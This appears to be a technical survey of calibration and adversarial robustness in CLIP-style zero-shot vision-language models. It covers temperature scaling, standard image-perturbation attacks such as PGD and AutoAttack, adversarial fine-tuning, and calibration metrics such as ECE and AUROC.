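# Calibration and Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models

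## How CLIP classifies an image and how an adversarial attack changes the answer

A zero-shot vision-language model sorts images into classes that a user names in ordinary words. Given a list such as dog, wolf and fox, the model compares the image with a short text for each entry and returns the closest match with a probability. It is called "zero-shot" because nobody has to collect labelled photographs of each class first. The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Their best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

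A user who relies on CLIP needs calibration and adversarial robustness as well as a high average score. Calibration means that CLIP's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Adversarial robustness means that its answer should stay the same when somebody deliberately makes small changes to the image. Both properties depend on how CLIP computes a probability from an image and a list of texts.

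### Two encoders and a temperature

CLIP contains two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same size. CLIP then rescales every embedding to length one, so only its direction matters. The cosine similarity of an image and a text is the dot product of their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

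Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The training objective raised the similarity of each image to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the batch. Classification also matches images to texts. For each class, the user fills in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder produces an embedding. The template helps because internet captions are rarely single words, and because a single word can be ambiguous (ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine). Using this template added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5.

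Write $v$ for the image embedding, $t_k$ for the text embedding of class $k$, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a positive number that divides the similarities. The probability of class $k$ among $K$ candidates is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v \cdot t_j/\tau)}.$$

The logit of class $k$ is $v \cdot t_k/\tau$. The full formula is the softmax, which makes the logits positive and scales them to add up to one. CLIP predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

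Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it together with the networks' weights. They capped the multiplier on the similarities, $1/\tau$, at 100 because training became unstable above that. The released model sits at the cap. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the learned temperature as 0.01, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) equivalently writes the logit as 100 times the cosine similarity. Training fitted this temperature, which sets CLIP's confidence, to the task of picking the right text out of 32,768, and the cap kept it from falling further. There is no particular reason why it should suit a choice among ten breeds of dog.

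### What the temperature does to confidence

CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) puts them at around 0.3 for a matching image and text and around 0.1 for a mismatched pair. CLIP therefore needs a low temperature to sharpen the differences. Suppose that the right class out of 1,000 has similarity 0.3 and the other 999 have 0.1. At a temperature of 0.07, the right class would get a probability of under 2%, because the small probabilities of the other classes add up. At 0.01, it would get practically all of the probability.

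With fewer and closer candidates, the same sharpening produces near-certainty from slender differences. Take an image of a dog and three classes:

| Class | Cosine similarity | Probability at temperature 0.01 | Probability at temperature 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.993 | 0.58 |
| wolf | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| fox | 0.20 | almost 0 | 0.14 |

The same label wins in both columns because dividing all the similarities by the same positive number, the temperature, cannot change their order. Accuracy is therefore identical at every temperature. The confidence does change, from 99% in one column to 58% in the other, and nothing in the image or the encoders determines which value to use.

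The ratio of two class probabilities is $\exp((s_i - s_j)/\tau)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two similarities and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, every additional 0.01 in the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At 0.07, it multiplies them by about 1.15. If the dog similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and the wolf similarity rises from 0.25 to 0.28, then at a temperature of 0.01 CLIP's probability for dog, the correct answer, drops from 0.993 to 0.27, and its probability for wolf rises to 0.73. If the dog similarity falls by another 0.02 and the wolf similarity rises by another 0.02, the probability for wolf reaches 0.993. Each similarity has then changed by 0.05 in total, a quarter of the usual difference in similarity between a matching and a non-matching text.

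The softmax also discards the overall level of the similarities, because it depends only on the differences between them. If the image shows a lorry and the three similarities are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.07, CLIP still reports dog with a confidence of about 98%, even though all three texts fit the image badly.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give four conditions: the model classified the original image correctly, it assigns the altered image to a different class, the altered image is still a valid image, and its distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Most work on CLIP measures distance with the $\ell_\infty$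 norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to $\epsilon$. Pixel values usually have 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level up or down, which is too small to see.

A change this small can matter because it applies to so many values. A common version of CLIP takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain about 150,000 values. To flip the answer in the dog example, an attacker must close a gap of 0.05 between two similarities, so each value needs to contribute only about a third of a millionth on average. Random noise would not close the gap, because most of the contributions would cancel, but an attacker with the model's weights can compute whether to raise or lower each value so that the contributions add up. OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so an attacker could realistically have this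 access.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main tool for both testing and training. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each value then moves by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit, and the process repeats:

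$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(n)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(n)}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the image after $n$ steps, $y$ is the correct class, $L$ is the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the operation that brings the image back within the budget. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

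Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will also withstand any attack that uses only gradients. This held up well for small image classifiers trained with their method. PGD was less dependable as a general test of defences, and one of the reasons applies directly to a model with a temperature of 0.01.

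The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches one. If the probability is close enough to one, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein showed this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Almost every entry of the original model's gradient was zero, and PGD rarely succeeded. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, the same attack found far more adversarial examples. Changing the temperature can therefore make a model look robust to a PGD test without making it more robust. Researchers who study both confidence and robustness have to guard against this.

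The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids most of the problem by working on the logits directly. In the form that Croce and Hein give, with $z$ for the logits, its loss is

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model errs, and it does not flatten out when the model is sure. Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and theirs succeeded every time. Their version has a further parameter, $\kappa$, for the lead that the wrong class must reach. In CLIP's units a lead of 5 is a similarity gap of 0.05, so an attacker who sets $\kappa$ to 5 is asking for an error at roughly 99% confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers would not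 catch it.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size whenever progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all logits are scaled by the same factor, so temperature does not affect it. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy (accuracy on adversarial examples) was lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

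Ordinary CLIP fails all of these tests. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a mid-sized version on 16 datasets with a budget of 1/255. Average accuracy was 64.45% on unaltered images, 3.46% under 100 steps of PGD, 4.06% under CW and 0.51% under AutoAttack. The exact figures deserve some caution, because another table in the same paper gives 5.58% under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same model. The PGD step was also as large as the whole budget, so an attack that starts from the original image can only leave each value alone or move it to the limit. Such a coarse search probably overstates the model's robustness slightly. The paper's version of AutoAttack also includes only the two PGD variants, without FAB and Square. The collapse itself is not in doubt, since *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial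 Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports a fall from 65.60% to 0.35% at a budget of 2/255 on a similar set of datasets.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, CLIP uses text to represent its classes, so an attacker has to choose a wording. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked images of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to one fixed template, which succeeded every time. When they compared the same altered images with longer descriptions from a language model, similarity had dropped in only 64.8% of cases. With a score that also matches descriptions to parts of the image, it had dropped in 28.6%. CLIP's robust accuracy is therefore always specific to the prompts used. Richer descriptions are not a defence on their own, because an attacker who knows them can target their average, as Zhang and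 colleagues go on to do.

### The zero-shot robustness protocol

The usual remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. This is difficult for CLIP because its appeal is that it works on classes it wasn't trained for. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) posed this problem and introduced the test that later work follows. Researchers fine-tune the image encoder on one labelled dataset, keep the text encoder frozen, and then measure accuracy on other datasets, with and without an attack. Mao and colleagues used ImageNet and 15 other datasets, and their method, TeCoA, improved average robust accuracy over plain CLIP by more than 31 points.

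Zhang and colleagues write the goal as a formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_T}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The inner part represents the attacker, who knows the task $T$ and the correct label $y$ and looks for the worst change $\delta$ within the budget. The outer part represents the defender, who chooses the image encoder's weights $\theta$ before knowing the task. Freezing the text encoder preserves the pre-trained embedding of every possible class description, including those that never appear in fine-tuning. The image encoder has to become more robust while keeping its outputs aligned with these embeddings.

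"Zero-shot" is used loosely here. Radford and colleagues apply it to unseen datasets, whose categories may already be familiar. For example, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both include dogs. They say that a dataset like CIFAR-10 mostly tests how a model handles a shift in the kind of image. The usual average over 16 datasets also includes the dataset used for fine-tuning.

Papers also differ in their settings, so only comparisons within one paper reliably show differences between methods. Mao and colleagues trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) against a 2-step PGD attack at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues got better results from the same method in *Robust CLIP* (2024) with 10 steps and 2 epochs, and trained their larger models at 2/255 and 4/255. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels,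 while Cui and colleagues used full ImageNet. At a budget of 1/255, TeCoA's average accuracy is 43.83% on unaltered images and 28.74% under AutoAttack in Lu and colleagues' paper, compared with 56.31% on unaltered images and 38.43% under attack in Cui and colleagues' paper. Since the method is the same, much of that gap must come from the training data, the attack and the choice of test sets.

The protocol measures accuracy on unaltered images and on attacked images. Neither accuracy depends on whether CLIP gave its answer with 58% or 99% confidence. Yet fine-tuning shifts the similarities between images and texts, and at a temperature of 0.01 even small shifts change the confidence a great deal. A model could therefore become more robust while its confidence becomes a better or worse guide to its accuracy. This raises the question of whether one model can be accurate, robust and well calibrated.

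## How calibration and uncertainty are measured

To measure accuracy, researchers count right answers. Calibration takes more work, because a single answer with 80% confidence is simply right or wrong, and only a group of such answers can be right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. Write $c$ for the confidence, $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the correct class. A model is perfectly calibrated if

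$$P(\hat y = y \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Researchers cannot measure calibration directly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and two images rarely get the same value. They therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

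A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The points for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few images.

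Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Take a model that makes 100 predictions at only two levels of confidence:

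| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, which many papers would report as 8%. The model is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second, but ECE has no sign, so the two gaps add instead of canceling. Some papers also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 here).

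### Why ECE tracks accuracy under attack

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy. To see why, let $a_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be its confidence. ECE then takes the form that *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses, and the bound follows because the sum of several absolute values is at least the absolute value of the sum:

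$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in B_m}(a_i - c_i)\right| \;\ge\; \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - c_i)\right| = \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|.$$

The bound holds for any choice of bins. In the example above, accuracy is 0.74 and mean confidence is 0.78, so ECE must be at least 0.04. The actual value is 0.08 because one row is overconfident and the other is underconfident. When all bins are overconfident, or all are underconfident, ECE equals the bound.

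Higher robust accuracy can lower ECE without improving the model's uncertainty estimates. Suppose an attack leaves a model with 5% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.85, so its ECE on the attacked images is at least 0.80. If adversarial fine-tuning raises robust accuracy to 30% and mean confidence stays at 0.85, this lower bound falls to 0.55. A model this overconfident is probably overconfident in every bin, in which case its ECE equals the bound both before and after fine-tuning. The 0.25 drop in ECE then comes entirely from the gain in accuracy.

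If a paper reports accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence, the same inequality shows that the mean confidence must lie within one ECE of the accuracy. A model with 30% robust accuracy and an ECE of 0.10 on attacked images has a mean confidence between 0.20 and 0.40 on those images, so it is much less confident than the model in the example.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. For example, a model might be right on half of its images and give a confidence of 0.501 to its right answers and 0.499 to its wrong ones. With 15 equal bins, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, both values fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, and ECE is zero. With ten bins, as in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, the boundary at 0.5 separates them, and ECE is 0.499. *Calibration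 through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that calibration error is discontinuous even without bins. In this example, the model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 0.5 to every answer, but raising the confidence of right answers by 0.001 and lowering that of wrong ones by the same amount would increase the error to about one half.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier they had already recalibrated, using a version of the error that squares the gaps before averaging. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice that.

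Limited data also causes an error in the other direction, making ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.8, the average gap between accuracy and confidence will be about 0.10 by chance alone. With 1,000 predictions it is about 0.01. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up rather than cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 predictions each, and the usual 15-bin measure consistently showed a substantial error. They found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number that minimises their upper bound on the bias. A fixed 15 bins is therefore too many for some datasets and too few for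 others.

Bins of equal width cause a further problem for a model with CLIP's low temperature. When only two classes compete, any image on which the leading class is ahead by more than about 0.026 in similarity falls into the top one of 15 bins. Adaptive ECE avoids this crowding by choosing the boundaries so that each of $R$ bins contains the same number of predictions:

$$\mathrm{aECE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(r) - \mathrm{conf}(r)\bigr|.$$

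According to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), this version depends less on the number of bins, and Roelofs and colleagues found it less biased. It still averages within bins, so errors in the same bin can cancel.

Newer methods avoid bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of the test data to learn a correction to the model's probabilities and another part to measure how much the correction helps. On average, the result cannot exceed the true error, and it can be split into overconfidence and underconfidence. However, on two-class problems with known true error, ECE with equal-count bins (adaptive ECE) was about as accurate for the ordinary average gap. Measuring the calibration of top-class confidence is also a two-class problem, since each answer is either right or wrong, so adaptive ECE is a reasonable choice for CLIP. This evidence is indirect,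 because the test used classifiers for tabular data, many of which were already well calibrated.

The choice of bins matters less when the effect is large. It could account for all of a one-percentage-point difference in ECE between two models on unaltered images, but not for an ECE of 0.80 under attack, because the lower bound on ECE holds for every choice of bins.

### Measures that use the other class probabilities

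ECE depends only on the probability of the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of other conditions. The doctor also needs the 10% to be reliable, but ECE does not test it.

Classwise ECE does. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, call it static calibration error and define it as

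$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\frac{n_{k,m}}{N}\,\bigl|f_{k,m} - q_{k,m}\bigr|.$$

For each of the $K$ classes, this metric bins all $N$ images by their predicted probability for that class. Bin $m$ for class $k$ holds $n_{k,m}$ images, whose mean probability for the class is $q_{k,m}$. The fraction of them that belong to the class is $f_{k,m}$. Adaptive calibration error is computed the same way, but with an equal number of images in each bin.

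The drawback of classwise ECE is that most of the probabilities in a long list of classes are close to zero and contribute almost nothing. The mean probabilities and the true shares each add up to one over all classes, so the double sum cannot exceed 2. Classwise ECE is therefore at most $2/K$, which is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.002 for 1,000. Averaging it over datasets with different numbers of classes would give nearly all the weight to those with the fewest. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, which adds another setting to choose.

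These choices affect which model looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten models per dataset using many versions of calibration error, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Average agreement was 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Two older measures need no bins at all. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average cross-entropy, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

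$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right)^2.$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both are proper scores, so a model gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities. NLL has no upper limit. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, an image whose correct class trails by 0.10 in similarity contributes at least 10 to the sum, while a correct answer at 99.3% confidence contributes 0.007. A few badly wrong answers can therefore dominate the average. The Brier score of a single prediction cannot exceed 2. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer it for this reason in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments.

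Neither NLL nor the Brier score measures calibration alone. The 100 predictions in the earlier table have a Brier score of 0.194 when it is computed only on whether each answer is right. Gaps between confidence and accuracy account for 0.007 of this. The other 0.187 would remain even if the model's confidence matched its accuracy exactly, at 0.80 and 0.65, because each confidence level would still include both right and wrong answers. So a large improvement in NLL or Brier score under attack may come mostly from better classification.

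### Can the model's uncertainty pick out its errors?

Uncertainty scores are useful for deciding which answers to reject or send to a person. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. Another is the entropy of the class probabilities, often called predictive uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For the dog, wolf and fox example in the previous section, the entropy is about 0.04 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.95 at 0.07, out of a possible 1.10. Entropy does not distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of evidence about the image. Methods based on Dirichlet distributions try to separate the two. A model can also express uncertainty by returning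 a set of possible classes.

The usual test of such a score is AUROC for error detection (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 100% and random scores give 50%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used plain confidence as the score and obtained 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Confidence was good enough to rank the answers even though its values were too high to take at face value. The wrong answers had a mean confidence of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100.

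ECE can also change while AUROC stays the same. In the earlier table, 26 answers are wrong and 74 are right, so there are 1,924 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 672 pairs, and 940 pairs are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (672 + 470)/1,924, or 59%. If the model reported 0.80 instead of 0.9 and 0.65 instead of 0.6, its ECE would drop from 0.08 to zero, but AUROC would still be 59% because the order of the answers would not change.

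In the extreme case, a model reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every image. If it is right 30% of the time under attack and always reports 0.30, all its predictions fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. On a new sample of images, ECE would differ from zero only by the chance variation in accuracy. However, right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so AUROC is exactly 50%. Any confidence threshold accepts or rejects all the answers together and so cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

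Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, argue that standard calibration inherently impairs error detection in vision-language models. They prove that if a perfectly calibrated model accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, the accuracy of those answers equals their mean confidence, which is below 100% unless the model is certain of all of them. This limits what calibration guarantees, but it doesn't show that calibration makes errors harder to detect, since a correction that keeps the answers in the same order by confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Their method improves that order by predicting a separate temperature for each image.

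AUROC is better than two common alternatives for comparing results on unaltered and attacked images, because both alternatives depend on the model's accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how frequent errors are, and *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that it can rise simply because a model makes more of them. When errors are the class to detect, random scores would get an AUPR of about 35% if the model is wrong on 35% of images, and about 95% if an attack makes it wrong on 95%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate among accepted answers as the threshold changes, and it also depends on accuracy, as *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) points out. This can be useful when a single number has to reflect both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation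 Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that an evaluation should count any effect of a confidence method on the classifier itself. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC does this and keeps the effect on accuracy separate from the effect on the confidence scores.

AUROC becomes unreliable when almost every answer is wrong. If an attack leaves only 5 of 1,000 images correctly classified, AUROC depends on how the model scored those five.

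### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. CLIP's logits are similarities divided by 0.01, so setting $T$ to 2 is the same as raising CLIP's own temperature to 0.02. In the dog example, confidence would fall from 0.993 to 0.92. Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

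Researchers choose $T$ by minimising NLL on images outside the test set, which must be labelled because NLL depends on the probability of the correct class. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Fitting takes a fraction of a second because NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model makes no errors on the labelled images, which can easily happen with a small set, the best $T$ is zero and the model becomes completely certain of its predictions.

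CLIP users usually have no labelled images for a new list of classes, so *Enabling Calibration* fits one temperature per model on labelled ImageNet images and reuses it for other datasets and prompts. This lowered average ECE for every model tested, though by less than fitting a separate temperature for each dataset did.

Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled images and the test images come from the same distribution, and an attack breaks that assumption. A temperature that lowers mean confidence to match an accuracy of 64% on unaltered images will not normally lower it enough to match an accuracy of 4% on attacked ones. Fitting $T$ on attacked images can also fail. If the correct class has a below-average logit on a typical attacked image, which a strong attack on a short list of classes could achieve, NLL keeps falling as $T$ grows, so the best fit gives all classes the same probability.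 With ten classes and 5% accuracy, ECE would be only 0.05, but confidence would be 10% on every image and could not be used to distinguish between them.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of classes within each image, but it can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose there are three classes, and the top class's similarity exceeds the other two by 0.02 and 0.20 on image A, and by 0.03 each on image B. At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP's confidence is higher on B (0.91 against 0.88). At 0.02, it is higher on A (0.73 against 0.69). AUROC can therefore change after temperature scaling, so an evaluation should measure it again.

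Comparing models before and after temperature scaling also shows whether scaling can correct the miscalibration caused by fine-tuning. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's calibration error. Temperature scaling corrected the miscalibration in models fine-tuned with LP-FT or WiSE-FT, but models fine-tuned with FLYP stayed overconfident.

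If adversarial fine-tuning only halves all the differences between similarities, it lowers confidence exactly as $T = 2$ would. The fine-tuned model may then have a much lower ECE than the original CLIP, but setting $T = 2$ in the original would give the same benefit. For a fair comparison, each model needs its own fitted temperature.

### What a joint evaluation should report

A paper that says a model is both robust and well calibrated should report the following for the original CLIP, for a standard robust baseline and for the new method:

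- Accuracy on unaltered images and on attacked images, with the attack, the budget and the prompts. Without both accuracies, readers cannot tell how much of a change in ECE comes from classification.
- ECE on unaltered and on attacked images, with the number and type of bins. Mean confidence is a useful addition because it shows the direction of the error.
- All of these for each dataset. If a model has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally large datasets and is right 90% of the time on one and 70% on the other, pooling the images gives an ECE of zero, although the error is 0.10 on each.
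- ECE before and after temperature scaling, with the source of the labelled images and whether they were attacked. The paper should also say whether the attack was run again at the new temperature, since rescaling the logits changes the gradients that some attacks follow.
- AUROC for error detection on unaltered and on attacked images, with the number of right and wrong answers behind each figure.

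NLL or the Brier score is easy to add. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues show that a correction applied after training cannot improve a model's ability to tell classes apart, so any drop in these scores after temperature scaling must come from better calibration. When two differently trained models are compared, a lower score may also reflect a better ability to tell classes apart.

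## Surveys of released models: how well calibrated CLIP is on unaltered images

In 2021, researchers at Google called CLIP well calibrated on ordinary images, but in 2023, researchers at Scale AI called it miscalibrated. The two teams had tested different versions of CLIP on different datasets. Later surveys of dozens of released models explain most of the disagreement. Much of CLIP's calibration error comes from its default temperature, and how well that temperature fits depends on the model's training data.

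### Two early verdicts

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families to see whether newer networks were still as overconfident as those Guo and colleagues had measured. They found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated. CLIP made zero-shot predictions from the ImageNet class names, while the other models had been trained on ImageNet's labelled images. The paper calls CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy", which compares it with other models but does not specify the size of its calibration error.

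In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, LeVine and colleagues measured the ECE of nine CLIP models trained on public data. They tested the models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a set of scene images in 397 classes. They compared each model's default temperature with the single ImageNet temperature described earlier and with a separate temperature for each test dataset.

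| Image encoder | Pretraining data | ECE, default | ECE, one temperature from ImageNet | ECE, temperature fitted per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
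| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.7% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 26.6% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. In a model's name, the letter gives the network's size (base, large or huge) and the number gives the patch width in pixels. The two LAION datasets hold 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from the web, while YFCC15M and CC12M hold about 15 million and 12 million.

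The ResNet-50 models have by far the largest errors, but they were also trained on less than a twentieth as much data as any other model in the table, so these rows don't separate the effect of architecture from that of data. The vision transformers allow a cleaner comparison because three of them appear with both LAION datasets. Each of the three has a lower default error with the larger dataset.

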